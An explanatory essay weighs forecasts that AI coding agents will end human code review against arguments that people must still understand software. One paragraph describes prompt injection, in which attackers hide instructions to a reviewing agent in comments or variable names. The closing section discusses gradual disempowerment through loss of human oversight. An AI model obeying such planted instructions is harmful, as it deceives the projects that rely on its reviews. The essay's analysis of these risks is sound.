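# Will AI coding tools make it unnecessary for people to understand software? The forecasts and their track record

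## What reading and understanding code are for

A computer program starts as source code, text in a programming language that a computer carries out and a person can read. For most of the history of computing, people wrote this code, and a colleague often checked it before anyone relied on it. AI systems now do much of the writing. Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the changes to the company's core code, according to *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Some developers and researchers expect people to stop reading code next and rely on testing instead. Others hold that somebody must still understand the programs that people depend on. Knowing what people gained from reading code helps to judge between these views.

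### One change, from request to repair

Suppose the manager of an online shop wants to offer 10% off any order of £50 or more. That request is a specification, a statement of what the program must do, and like most specifications it is incomplete. The manager has not thought about customers who also have a voucher, or about what happens when someone returns goods.

A developer finds the part of the shop's program that works out prices and adds two lines. In the programming language Python they might look like this:

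```python
if order.total >= 50:
    order.total = order.total * 0.90
```

The developer also writes tests, short programs that feed in an order and compare the result with the right answer. One test checks that a £49 order still costs £49, and another checks that a £50 order now costs £45. Both join the test suite, which runs automatically after every change. The older tests check for regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and fail after it.

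Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows the lines added and removed, with a note on its purpose. In code review, a colleague reads it, asks questions, may request corrections, and approves it. Merging the pull request then makes the change part of the main program. Some companies also employ quality assurance (QA) testers, who use the shop as a customer would, filling a basket and paying. Finally, the new version goes into production, where real customers use it.

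Some weeks later a customer buys three items at £20 each, pays £54 after the discount, and returns one. The refund part of the program is older than the discount and pays back the list price of £20, although the customer paid only £18 for the item. Every test passed because nobody had written one for returning a discounted item. A developer now has to trace the loss to its cause and correct it without breaking anything else. The manager also has to decide whether the discount should lapse, since the goods the customer kept come to £40, which is below the threshold. Reading the code can't settle this because nobody ever decided it. If the discount does lapse, the right refund is £14.

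### What a coding agent does

A coding agent can do the developer's share of this work. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results, and tries again until it reaches the goal. Given the manager's one sentence, an agent can find the pricing code, write the two lines and the tests, and open the pull request.

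By December 2026 that is an easy job. Monperrus reports that the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, rose from under 2% to more than 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task length at which the leading model succeeds half the time had risen from about five hours to about twelve (with an error range of 5 to 66 hours) between two releases ten weeks apart. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. 余 reports that in November, Anthropic's engineers had Claude Fable 5.2 direct more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days, starting from an empty folder, and got a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop.

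AI tools do less well in everyday work than such projections suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the projections with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, extrapolating METR's chart gives a task length of nearly 27 hours, while the companies' own data imply about ten minutes. One reason for a gap is that METR's test tasks are self-contained, have success criteria that a machine can check, and suit a newcomer who knows little about the project (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Knowledge of the project helps with the refund error because the problem isn't visible in the two new lines, though an agent that searched the whole program might well find it.

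### Reading, understanding and answering for code

When the same developer wrote a change, understood it and took the blame if it failed, there was little reason to distinguish between these things, but there is now that agents can write the code. Four claims about the future of software are easy to confuse but very different: that AI writes the code, that nobody reads it, that nobody understands it, and that nobody is accountable for it.

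Reading code here means going through the program text, as opposed to running the program or asking an AI about it. Comprehension is the ability to explain why a program behaves as it does, predict its behaviour and change it safely. A developer who never opens the file with the discount rule might still learn to predict the refunds correctly by questioning the agent closely and trying a few dozen orders. Another might have written the two lines three years ago and remember nothing about them. A hurried reviewer can read every line and understand very little. The team then has what some developers call comprehension debt, which is code it has accepted before anyone can explain it.

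A person may have to answer for code without being able to read it. The shop's manager has to explain the wrong refunds to the owner and the accountant, but may never have seen a line of Python. Even people who expect most code reading to stop tend to want a person to remain accountable. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026), who helps build a coding tool and acknowledges that interest, drops his old advice to review every line of generated code but still wants a person to own each decision to ship. Monperrus would end compulsory human review for most changes but keep it for high-risk ones and for regulated code where a named human must bear legal responsibility.

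People can also understand a program at different levels. At the line level, they know what each statement does. At the design level, they know how the parts fit together and why they are arranged that way. At the behaviour level, they know what the program does, as seen from outside, for a given input.

The discount rule shows that a person can have one of these without the others. A new employee who knows Python can explain both lines in a minute, including that `>=` lets an order of exactly £50 qualify. The same employee doesn't know about the refund problem, because those lines have nothing to do with refunds. The senior developer who designed the pricing and refund parts would think of that problem as soon as they heard about the discount, without opening a file. But if the agent had typed `>` instead of `>=`, the senior developer would not know, and customers with £50 orders would pay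 full price. The manager would catch that mistake with the first £50 order when trying out the shop, but can't say how the program will treat a combination that nobody has tried, or why.

Tests and QA check how software behaves. Someone reading code starts with individual lines and, if they already know the surrounding code, can work out the design from them.

### What code review was meant to do

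Reading other people's code as a systematic engineering procedure goes back to IBM in the 1970s. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) set out a process he called inspection, which took about four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each first studied the material alone to understand the design and its logic. Then they met, and one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud while the group looked for errors. The paraphrase had to cover every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The group was not to debate better designs or look for solutions, because Fagan thought a team works best with one aim at a time. Sessions stopped after two hours because people found fewer errors beyond that. His working rate for operating-system and similar code was 150 lines an hour,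 so a team holding two full sessions a day, the most he considered acceptable, would cover about 600 lines.

The argument for spending so much labour was that errors cost far more to correct late than early. Fagan put the difference at 10 to 100 times. In one systems project, inspections of the design and code found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development, before any testing on a machine. In a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors; the programmers' first tests found the rest, and six months of use turned up no more. Fagan invented the method he was measuring, and he warned against treating IBM's data as typical. The percentages also count only errors that somebody eventually found. Even so, they show what reading could achieve under good conditions, when people prepared, read slowly and made sure they understood the design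 before looking for faults.

Most teams did not keep that up. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), blamed the time it took and the need to get everybody into a meeting. A lighter practice spread instead, close to the pull request described above, in which colleagues use a software tool to comment on a change whenever they get to it. Bacchelli and Bird studied what this lighter review achieved at Microsoft, where they watched and interviewed 17 people as they worked on reviews, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments into categories by hand.

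Finding defects was the programmers' leading motive, ranked first by 44%. Improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as making it more readable, was second with 39%. The first-place shares across all motives add up to more than 100%, so some people seem to have ranked several first. The comments showed a different pattern from these stated motives.

| What the review comments concerned | Number, of 570 | Share |
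|---|---|---|
| Code improvements (the largest category) | 165 | 29% |
| Defects (fourth of nine categories) | 78 | 14% |
| Pointing the author to something to learn from | 12 | 2% |

The second-largest category of review comments was questions and answers about what a change did and why. Most of the 78 comments on defects were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Six were about high-level problems and five were about security. In the shop example, these reviewers would have had a fair chance of spotting a `>` that should have been `>=`, but would have been much less likely to ask about refunds.

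Osmani takes the 14% as a sign that review was never mostly about bugs. That may be right, but the figure is weaker support than it looks. It is a share of comments, and Bacchelli and Bird did not measure how many defects reviewers missed or what the ones they caught would have cost. They sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which excluded any bug that a reviewer raised in one comment and the author fixed without replying. All the data came from one company, where reviewers often talked to the author in person and left no record. Osmani describes the other comments as teaching, sharing context, suggesting better approaches and keeping team norms. Going by the categories, many of them were about tidying up the code or trying to work out what the change was for.

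Code review matters most here. Understanding the change was the clearest difficulty to emerge from the interviews, and the surveyed programmers said that finding defects demands more understanding than any other purpose of review. About 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. These are programmers' beliefs, and nobody checked them against a count of bugs. They do fit Fagan's procedure, in which participants studied the design before searching for errors.

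People who read code find deep faults largely by using knowledge they already have, some of which comes from earlier reading. All but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason for doing code reviews. A team that stops reading code loses a check on its current changes and, unless it finds another way to learn, also becomes worse at checking later ones.

The volume of code makes the old arrangement hard to keep. Osmani cites an Anthropic figure that its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and he does not believe anyone reads eight times as much with care. Teams will have to give something up, though not necessarily the same thing everywhere. A shop might drop line-level understanding of its discount rules without much harm and still need someone who knows that refunds depend on prices. The makers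 of a drug pump may need both kinds of understanding. What is true for the agents of December 2026 may also not be true for those of 2030. A forecast therefore needs to specify which level of understanding people will be able to do without, for which software, and by when.

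## The view that testing will replace reading

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, supports leaving code unread, even though he says he writes very clean code because he wants it to be readable. In *Control the ideas, not the code*, published in July 2026 under the name antirez, he argued that many programmers now have less impact than they could because they look at the code. He still wants someone to know how the program should work and why, rather than ask an agent for a finished product and accept whatever comes back. But he thinks a person who controls the design gains little from reading the code.

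Sanfilippo asks how anyone is supposed to review 5,000 lines of code a day. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, four people would need to meet for 33 hours to review them. Sanfilippo also finds agents very good at the scale of a single function and worse, though improving, at larger ideas, so someone reading function by function is checking the part that least needs it. He finds it much faster to describe the design he wants, ask the agent how it built a given part, and judge whether the answer is the right model. Finally, reading code uses up part of an eight-hour working day that could go to deciding where the software should go, thinking of optimisations and doing QA.

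People who test software instead of reading its code give up understanding it line by line, but still understand its design and behaviour. This works only if the coding agent's description of the design matches the code it wrote, and if small mistakes, such as `>` instead of `>=` in a shop's discount rule, show up when somebody uses the program.

Sanfilippo's evidence is his work on DwarfStar, a program for running openly available AI models on one's own computers. He had agents write all the code for two such models, compared the results with other people's implementations, and found that theirs sometimes contained more errors than the agents' code, though he gives no counts. He also had a test oracle, a source of correct outputs to compare against, which a company writing its own pricing rules usually lacks.

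Sanfilippo has not yet acted on his own argument in Redis, his best-known program, where he still checks all the AI-written code. When another developer, Matteo Collina, reminded him of this, Sanfilippo agreed but called the checking mostly pointless. His stated reason for continuing is respect for users, not safety, because many of them will open the files and change things by hand. He expected reviews by Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 to find far more errors in his latest change than he would. He would rather spend the time on QA and on a file called DESIGN.md, which would explain each data structure in ordinary language so that the next person could learn the ideas and then direct an agent.

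Sanfilippo's other qualification concerns young programmers, who may not have enough experience to form a mental model of a program. He writes that nobody knows yet whether they will need to understand closely how a given piece of code works. He thinks they should learn to write programs, perhaps by building a small interpreter or database, and he doubts that checking an agent's output is the right exercise. His own ability to judge a design from an agent's description comes from years of writing code, and he doesn't say how people will acquire it once they stop writing code themselves.

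### How an agent carries out QA

A month earlier, in *A new era for software testing*, antirez had described the kind of QA he has in mind. A test suite can run every line of a program and still miss most of the situations the program can get into. Human testers used to cover some of the gap by hand, and often skipped it for lack of time. He now gives that work to an agent, as follows:

1. He writes a text file that tells the agent to act as a QA engineer for a new release. It opens with practical details such as the addresses of the test machines and the key for logging in.
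2. The agent looks up every change since the last released version and works out what each could affect.
3. It goes down a list of checks, with most attention to the affected parts. For DwarfStar, it has to run a model across two MacBooks and confirm that the output is coherent, and make sure that nothing has become slower.
4. It can also play the critical user, and report new features that are surprising, poorly documented or sloppy.

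The instructions to the agent can be short. Sanfilippo doesn't state the expected speed, because it changes with every release, but the agent can presumably time the old version and compare the new one with it. To test Arrays, a new Redis feature, he had an agent build a large application that used it, set up the database as a company would in production, simulate days of use by many people, and look for anything odd.

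An agent that simulated a week of the shop's customers would very probably return some discounted goods, and might well report that the refunds were wrong. It could not determine whether the discount should lapse, but it could ask.

The method adds to the existing test suite rather than replacing it, and in the second step the agent reads the code changes, though no person does. Both details limit what the method shows about reading. Sanfilippo does not report how many bugs it found. He has "the feeling" that such QA may partly make up for the lower quality of code written at high speed. He concedes that AI output does not match the structure and economy of the best hand-written software, but he thinks it is usually better than decent hand-written code if someone manages it well.

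William Martin, a developer who once reviewed code by hand, goes further in *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026), where he takes "I will not read a line of this code" as a fixed constraint. For a service that reports live American football scores, he writes down what users need: correct scores, answers within 200 milliseconds, and no leaked passwords. He never lets the agents decide these requirements, but they write the code and the tests, and he reads neither. Different AI models review the result, and then he uses the service himself and tries to break it. When everything passes, he knows only that he has found nothing to fix. Martin says that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but he accepts the risk in exchange for speed.

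### Monperrus's three premises

Sanfilippo and Martin argue from their own daily work. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, wants to change the general rule, and in a June 2026 paper he bases his argument on three premises.

Monperrus's first premise is that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply and in greater volume. He lists the goals as finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its program is changing. A human reviewer reads the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests, each function's history and the documentation, then write a fix and run it, at any hour. The agent can also write an explanation when a change merges, which he considers more reliable than a busy colleague's passing comment.

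These are real advantages, but Monperrus ran no experiment to measure them. For the quality of AI review, he relies mainly on a 2022 paper by Li and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn. The 2022 paper is about CodeReviewer, a model trained to comment on code changes, not an agent of the kind he describes. His newest source on security compares agents with professionals at penetration testing (trying to break into systems), a skill related to code review. He offers no separate argument for team awareness, and later concedes that teams risk losing the informal conversations that spread knowledge. He suggests pair programming and mentoring to address this.

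The studies' age makes them weaker evidence about current agents, but agents in 2026 are far stronger than a 2022 model, so the premise may be truer than the studies suggest. There is still no direct comparison on the same set of known defects. In a longer draft from May, Monperrus listed that comparison as an open research question and admitted that without it, claims of agent superiority "rest on proxy evidence". The June paper omits both the admission and the question of whether one agent can reliably find another's mistakes.

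John Allspaw, of the firm Adaptive Capacity Labs, objects to the list of goals itself. In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (2026), he argues that splitting review into functions and showing that a machine can perform each one leaves out what a person does across them. If an experienced engineer can't follow a change, that is itself a finding. Reviewers also know things that no file records, such as that the legal department has just forbidden logging a certain field. Somebody could tell an agent some of this, but they would first have to realise that it matters. Thorsten Ball, who helped create the coding agent Amp, said in the talk *Think Harder* (2026) that he routinely gives agents screenshots, including one of a long team conversation.

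Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, passes on David Poll's argument that review also decides whether a change should be part of the product at all, and says this is close to his own view. Ankit Jain, who runs the developer-tools company Aviator, has a good answer in the company's *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*. He argues that a team should make that judgement while planning, because the decision has already been made by the time 500 lines of code arrive. That works for teams that plan carefully, but as Allspaw points out, review is often the last chance for other teams to ask whether a change should be made.

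The second premise is that having agents write code and humans review it is a dead end, because the review gives no real assurance and cannot keep up. Monperrus writes that agents produce plausible code with subtle errors, and that tired people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. For the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp code, he cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft. The paper's description may fit what happens now, but it can't be evidence of how people review agents' code because it was written long before agents existed.

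His argument about volume is stronger, although better figures come from elsewhere. Jain, in *How to Kill the Code Review* (2026), cites data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91%. The longer review time is hard to reconcile with the claim that review is only a formality, since a formality would take seconds. But people may be reading for longer, or changes may be waiting longer in a queue. Either way, a shortage of readers is a reason to choose what they read, and doesn't show that their reading is worthless.

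The third premise is that the drawbacks of compulsory review now outweigh its benefits, because agents are catching more defects and leaving fewer for people to find. Monperrus says review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, routinely delays changes by more than 24 hours, and causes some friction between colleagues. He does not estimate how many defects people still catch after an agent has reviewed the code, or what those defects would cost if missed. One missed fault in a payment system could cost more than many hours of developers' time.

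He also calls agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same input. Tests and type checks normally work that way, but a language model can approve a change on one run and object to it on the next. Jain, who wants to abolish code review altogether, is more careful and would have the model write a script to do the verification instead of relying on the model's own judgment.

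Even if all three premises hold, people still do much of the work. Monperrus reserves high-risk code, regulated code and new architecture for human approval, and in his conclusion he adds changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The shop's refund problem belongs in that last group, since the manager had never decided the rule. But the two new lines look routine, so a system that sorts changes by risk could easily approve them without human review.

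### The objections he answers

Monperrus raises five objections to his own proposal. One is that an agent may miss a defect and silently approve the change, where an unsure human would speak up. He would require several independent agents to agree before a change goes in, and train them to admit uncertainty. Another is that the models that write and review code may share blind spots. He suggests using models specialised in security, but specialisation doesn't guarantee different blind spots. Martin mixes models from different makers, which seems a better remedy, though he notes that even these can all agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

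Monperrus doesn't solve the problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. He acknowledges that no defence fully works and that human reviewers don't have this weakness, and he advises organisations to plan for the threat. This is a serious gap for open-source projects, which accept changes from strangers and which he expects to benefit because their maintainers are so short of time.

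He answers the objection that agents don't understand a program's architecture well enough by saying that reviewers of individual changes rarely check architecture anyway, and that it belongs in design documents and separate reviews. The Microsoft review comments support him, since very few of them concerned high-level problems. But his answer assumes that teams hold those separate reviews.

Lastly, an agent might not notice that a change violates users' privacy, and a named person is legally expected to answer for harm. Monperrus says ethical questions should be handled when setting requirements and when monitoring the software after release, with people stepping in when an agent flags a change. Allspaw thinks this misses how accountability works, because people examine a change differently when they know they will answer for it, though neither writer offers data.

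### Forecasts with and without a date

David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, predicted in *Nobody is going to read the code* (12 May 2026) that within 12 months most developers would not look at code at all. His reasoning is nearly the opposite of Monperrus's. He thinks AI tools are still much worse than people at writing correct code. A CodeRabbit report he cites, on 470 open-source pull requests, found that logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in AI-written changes and security issues were up to 2.74 times as common. He argues that reviewers find these faults hard to see, and that nobody can review 10,000 lines the way they would review 100. He therefore expects automated tools to read the code while developers check that the result does what they asked for.

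Worse code would ordinarily be a reason to read more of it, so Loker's argument holds only if people can't do the reading and machines can. He admits that most teams lack the systems to catch what AI gets wrong. The faulty code and overwhelmed reviewers he describes are also reasons to buy what CodeRabbit sells. His forecast has a clear deadline in May 2027, but he doesn't specify how to judge whether it came true. He doesn't say how to measure "most developers", or whether a glance at a few lines counts as looking.

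Jain set an earlier deadline, writing on 3 March that code reviews would die in 2026. Less than four weeks of that year remain. Companies have spent much of it trying to keep review manageable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a boom in AI review tools since February and says larger companies are building their own, such as an inbox at Uber that assigns reviews to people. In his follow-up for Aviator, which sells tools for teams that ship AI-written code, Jain stood by the general direction of his forecast but said he didn't expect anyone to stop reviewing code overnight, and that "the tools aren't ready".

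Jain described a trial of the alternative, in which his team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification and an agent then produced about 6,000 lines of code from it. A second agent checked the code against 65 acceptance criteria in six minutes. The code met 60 of them, failed four and partly met one. The trial shows how quickly an agent can compare code with a list, but Jain doesn't mention anyone confirming the 60 passes, and such a list can't cover cases its writers didn't think of. He does say that reviewing the specification caught problems that would have meant a full rework later.

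Ball makes the broadest claim. "Code review will die", he wrote in September in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026), and added that it was already dead. He expects that people won't be able to find a bug in a model's code in any reasonable time, and that they will review how a system fits together without reading it line by line. Amp already works partly this way. According to the episode notes for Latent Space's podcast interview *Amp*, the team releases 15 times a day with no code reviews, and Ball says AI writes 99% of the product. He has an obvious interest in the success of coding agents.

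Ball also thinks unit tests, the small automatic checks of individual parts, might disappear too, because code from a model that makes no mistakes wouldn't need checking. He expects the remaining bugs to come mostly from people asking for the wrong thing. Sanfilippo, by contrast, wants to move his hours from reading to testing. Ball's example is a 900-line program for a small circuit board. It worked the first time, but one program is weak evidence, and he doesn't say when he expects the change. He thinks new software will take a generation to replace old, and that some people will still have jobs writing code in ten years.

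| Forecast or proposal | What people stop doing | What people keep | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, March 2026 | Reviewing code | Specifications, and sensitive changes such as login code | By the end of 2026 |
| Loker, May 2026 | Looking at code, for most developers | Checking that the result matches the request | By May 2027 |
| Monperrus, June 2026 | Compulsory review of routine changes | High-risk, regulated and architectural decisions | Justified now; no date for general adoption |
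| Sanfilippo, July 2026 | Reading code, in most projects | Design and QA; for now, all AI-written code in Redis | Now |
| Ball, September 2026 | Line-by-line review, perhaps unit tests | How the system fits together | "Already dead"; a generation for old software |

Loker predicts what developers will do, while Monperrus argues about what they should do. Either could be right without the other. Developers under pressure might stop reading code by May 2027 even though agents miss serious faults, or agents might become better reviewers than people while cautious companies keep requiring human approval for years.

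None of the five expects people to stop understanding software altogether. Geoffrey Huntley, who says he hasn't written code by hand in two years, argues in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable* (2026) that people can give up reading code but must still be able to get an explanation of it. The computer scientist Nir Shavit expects even the option of reading to disappear. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), he compares programming with chess and Go, where programs first imitated people and then, after training against themselves, made moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. But a chess program learns from wins and losses, and most software has no such clear result to learn from. If Shavit is right, people will depend on an AI system for both the code and its explanation, and won't be able to check the explanation by reading the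 code.

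## The view that people must still understand the software they rely on

Sanfilippo would stop reading code but still want someone to know how the program works and why. Most defenders of reading code want that too, but they doubt that anyone can know a program that well for long without reading its code. Their arguments concern what happens when a program has to change, how people work out what they want from it, who is responsible when it fails, and who controls it.

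### A program as its builders' theory

The argument about change goes back to a 1984 lecture by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur held that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents are by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

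His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can carry out. A team he calls group A had written a good one. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group B got the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and, under a contract, group A's personal advice.

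Group B sent its plans for the new features to group A for review. In several major cases, group A saw at once that the plans ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B had proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, but group A could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

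Naur thought that a programmer with the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, say why it is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Group B was weak at recognising these resemblances. Naur believed this skill could not be reduced to written rules, just as nobody can write down what makes two faces alike. In the online shop, a developer with this skill would see that a return is a sale in reverse, so any change to prices affects refunds.

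He concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. He wrote that rebuilding the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible".

Naur bases a large claim on a few cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. The compiler case is also a problem for defenders of code review. Group B had the code and was highly motivated, so if anything the case shows that reading code isn't enough. Naur's remedy was for newcomers to work alongside people who already understood the program.

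His other case, a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, is more relevant to whether reading is necessary. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other useful documents. Programmers at individual sites, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly ran into problems that the first team easily solved.

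*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's argument to AI. Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, taught a course in which student teams built products quickly. By week eight, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey calls the loss of shared understanding cognitive debt, and the lack of recorded goals and reasons intent debt. Her diagnosis is plausible, but she concedes that the code may have been messy too, and she doesn't compare the team with one that had equally messy code but understood its program.

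Goedecke, who accepts Naur's account, gives the best reply in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*. He admits that his theory of a system is less detailed than it was when he wrote every line. But he argues that every mental model leaves things out, and that developers who knew their own code thoroughly often knew little about the operating system underneath it. He runs two or three agents at a time and rejects about 80% of their output at a glance because it doesn't fit his mental model. He reviews the rest carefully, and about half of that becomes a pull request. His practice supports reading much less code, though he still reads the code he keeps.

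Goedecke also thinks that agents build theories. Their logs show them guessing how a system works, testing the guess and revising it, and when he races them to find a bug, they sometimes win. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, denies that language models have any theory in Naur's sense, but admits that he is arguing from authority. Agents now find and fix faults in large programs they have never seen, which is hard to do without something that works like a theory. But they lose it when the session ends and have to start again from the code and documents, much as group B would have without group A.

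Monperrus, who wants to end most compulsory human review, would keep the knowledge in code rather than in anyone's mind. His *Knowledge as Code* (2026) treats code as a store of knowledge that can check itself. In his simplified radiotherapy example, the program records how much radiation one particular machine delivers. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more, a check that a written manual can't perform.

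You can run the program to check whether the dose is right, but that won't show you why the designer arranged the code in a certain way. Naur had already pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in several correct ways, only some of which fit the theory. Group B's patches might have passed every test and still caused problems years later.

Naur's advice on dead programs now supports the opposing view. He preferred to throw away the old code and let a new team solve the problem afresh, because fitting a theory to somebody else's program is slow and frustrating. Agents have made rewriting much less work than it was in 1985, so losing the theory should do less harm. Storey suggests having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way to help a team recover its understanding. But somebody still has to know what the old program was for and which of its oddities the customers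 depend on.

### Finding out what the program should do

In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), Alex Ewerlöf, an engineer who builds AI tools, disputes the claim that AI has made programming easy. He describes code as "a side artifact of reaching clarity". In his view, people start with a vague wish and discover what they meant by working it out exactly. For example, a shop manager might want 10% off large orders without having thought about returns. Anyone writing the refund function has to choose how much to pay back for discounted goods, and will probably ask. A request in English can leave that amount unspecified, and an AI agent may make a plausible guess.

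The argument would hold even if agents never made a mistake in the code, since the agents would still need to know what to build. But it is overstated, because the developer in the shop example wrote the discount by hand and still didn't think of refunds. Writing code forces a developer to decide what those lines should do, but it may not prompt any decisions about the rest of the software.

Ewerlöf's summary lists three cases in which nobody needs to read the code:

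- a proof of concept, built to show that an idea can work
- personal software, where the author is also the user
- cyberattacks, where the attacker knows the code is risky and points the risk at somebody else

The essay also makes an exception for throwaway automation when the budget only covers checking the results. For everything else, it recommends basing the time spent on understanding code on how much risk the code's owner can tolerate.

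One reply is that people can clarify their thinking without code. Willison (2025) quotes the programming trainer Jason Gorman as saying that the hard part has always been turning vague, contradictory human thinking into precise logic, whether programmers punched cards or prompted a language model. If the thinking is what matters, people could do it in a plan or a specification. Ward (2026) says in *The last reader* that he has done this. He no longer reads code and has moved his effort to research and planning, where AI can quickly build a trial version to answer a question before development starts.

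For many questions, trying the software must be better than reading its code. A manager who spends an afternoon using a working online shop will learn things about what she wants that she couldn't learn from a Python file. But she will learn only about the situations she tries, and she could easily spend the afternoon buying things without returning any.

Specifications can also take longer to read than programs. classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* describes a software library that Drew Breunig published without any code, as 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests. The post's author asked Claude to implement it, and Claude wrote 250 lines of Python. Someone who knows Python and wants to know exactly what the library does therefore has half as many lines to read in the code as in the specification. One small library doesn't prove much, though, and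 the specification may have explained things that the code leaves out.

### Answering for failures

Ewerlöf writes, "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so a person has to answer for what it produces. That person needs to understand the software to work out why it failed and repair it. In *Agentic Programming*, Fowler (2026) likewise holds people responsible for both what software does and how it works, even when agents write it.

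*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that code review and records of authorship depend on whoever made a change being available to explain it later. An AI agent is no longer available once its session ends.

People can feel responsible for code they don't understand. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) studied students whose agents wrote specifications and code. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it to the project. Just over half, 17 students, felt responsible for its defects, but six of them could not change the code without the agent. The sample is small and limited to students, but a professional in the same position could apologise for a fault and do little to fix it without the agent.

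Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, thinks the argument treats separate questions as one. He imagines a model that writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. A developer approves the change without paying close attention, the program crashes, and a student cannot enrol. There may be different answers to who wrote the faulty expression, who should have caught it and who must now get the student enrolled. An organisation can owe the student a working service, and provide one, even if nobody there understood that line. Camargo would rather settle in advance who can stop a release and who investigates, repairs and explains a failure.

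Camargo cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis with 30 participants. As the AI contributed more, the participants felt less ownership of the code, but their willingness to accept accountability stayed fairly stable. It is easy to be willing before anything has gone wrong, and Camargo acknowledges that the studies he cites don't show how people behave after a failure.

Managers already answer for code they can't read, but they can ask someone who understands it. Simon Wardley, who writes about business strategy, makes this point in a comment on *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), a post on the software engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog, Surfing Complexity. Wardley argues that an executive who never looks at code has handed over attention, while "comprehension still remains in the chain" of managers and developers below. If the developers also stop understanding the code,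 the person named as accountable will have nobody to ask. That person could then become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

Accountability therefore requires somebody who can find out why the software failed and has the authority to act on what they find. This is a weaker requirement than Ewerlöf's, because the person could learn how the software works after it fails, provided the repair can wait that long.

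Ward accepts that some damage can't wait, such as a break-in through a security hole, but he doesn't think having people read the code prevents it. He points to flaws in the programming language PHP that were disclosed in October 2026 after more than a decade in its code. His example is less one-sided than he makes it, because a PHP developer who was fixing another bug in 2024 noticed signs of one of the flaws. The team didn't act on this because they found no concrete way to exploit the flaw, couldn't settle on a fix and had other priorities. Security researchers working with AI models later turned the flaws into working attacks.

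### Control at one remove

The argument about control concerns more than any single failure. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, illustrates this. At first its developers wrote the code themselves and knew it line by line. Then they let agents write more of it, but they still knew the programming language and its hidden assumptions. In 2026 agents moved the program to a different language, and tests, audits and more AI took over much of the supervision.

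Each step may have been sensible. The developers still decide what Bun should do, but they now steer it through AI systems whose work they would struggle to check on their own. Other programs built on Bun depend on that work too. Some AI risk researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a wider process of this kind, in which people lose power to AI systems bit by bit, without a conflict or a sudden takeover. Competition makes the process hard to reverse, since a company that stops to relearn its own code may fall behind those that don't.

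This kind of dependence already exists on a smaller scale. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when there is a bug, people can't understand the code, so they let the AI analyse and fix it, and then run regression tests. The fix may be good, but the team knows no more about the program than before and will need the AI again for the next bug.

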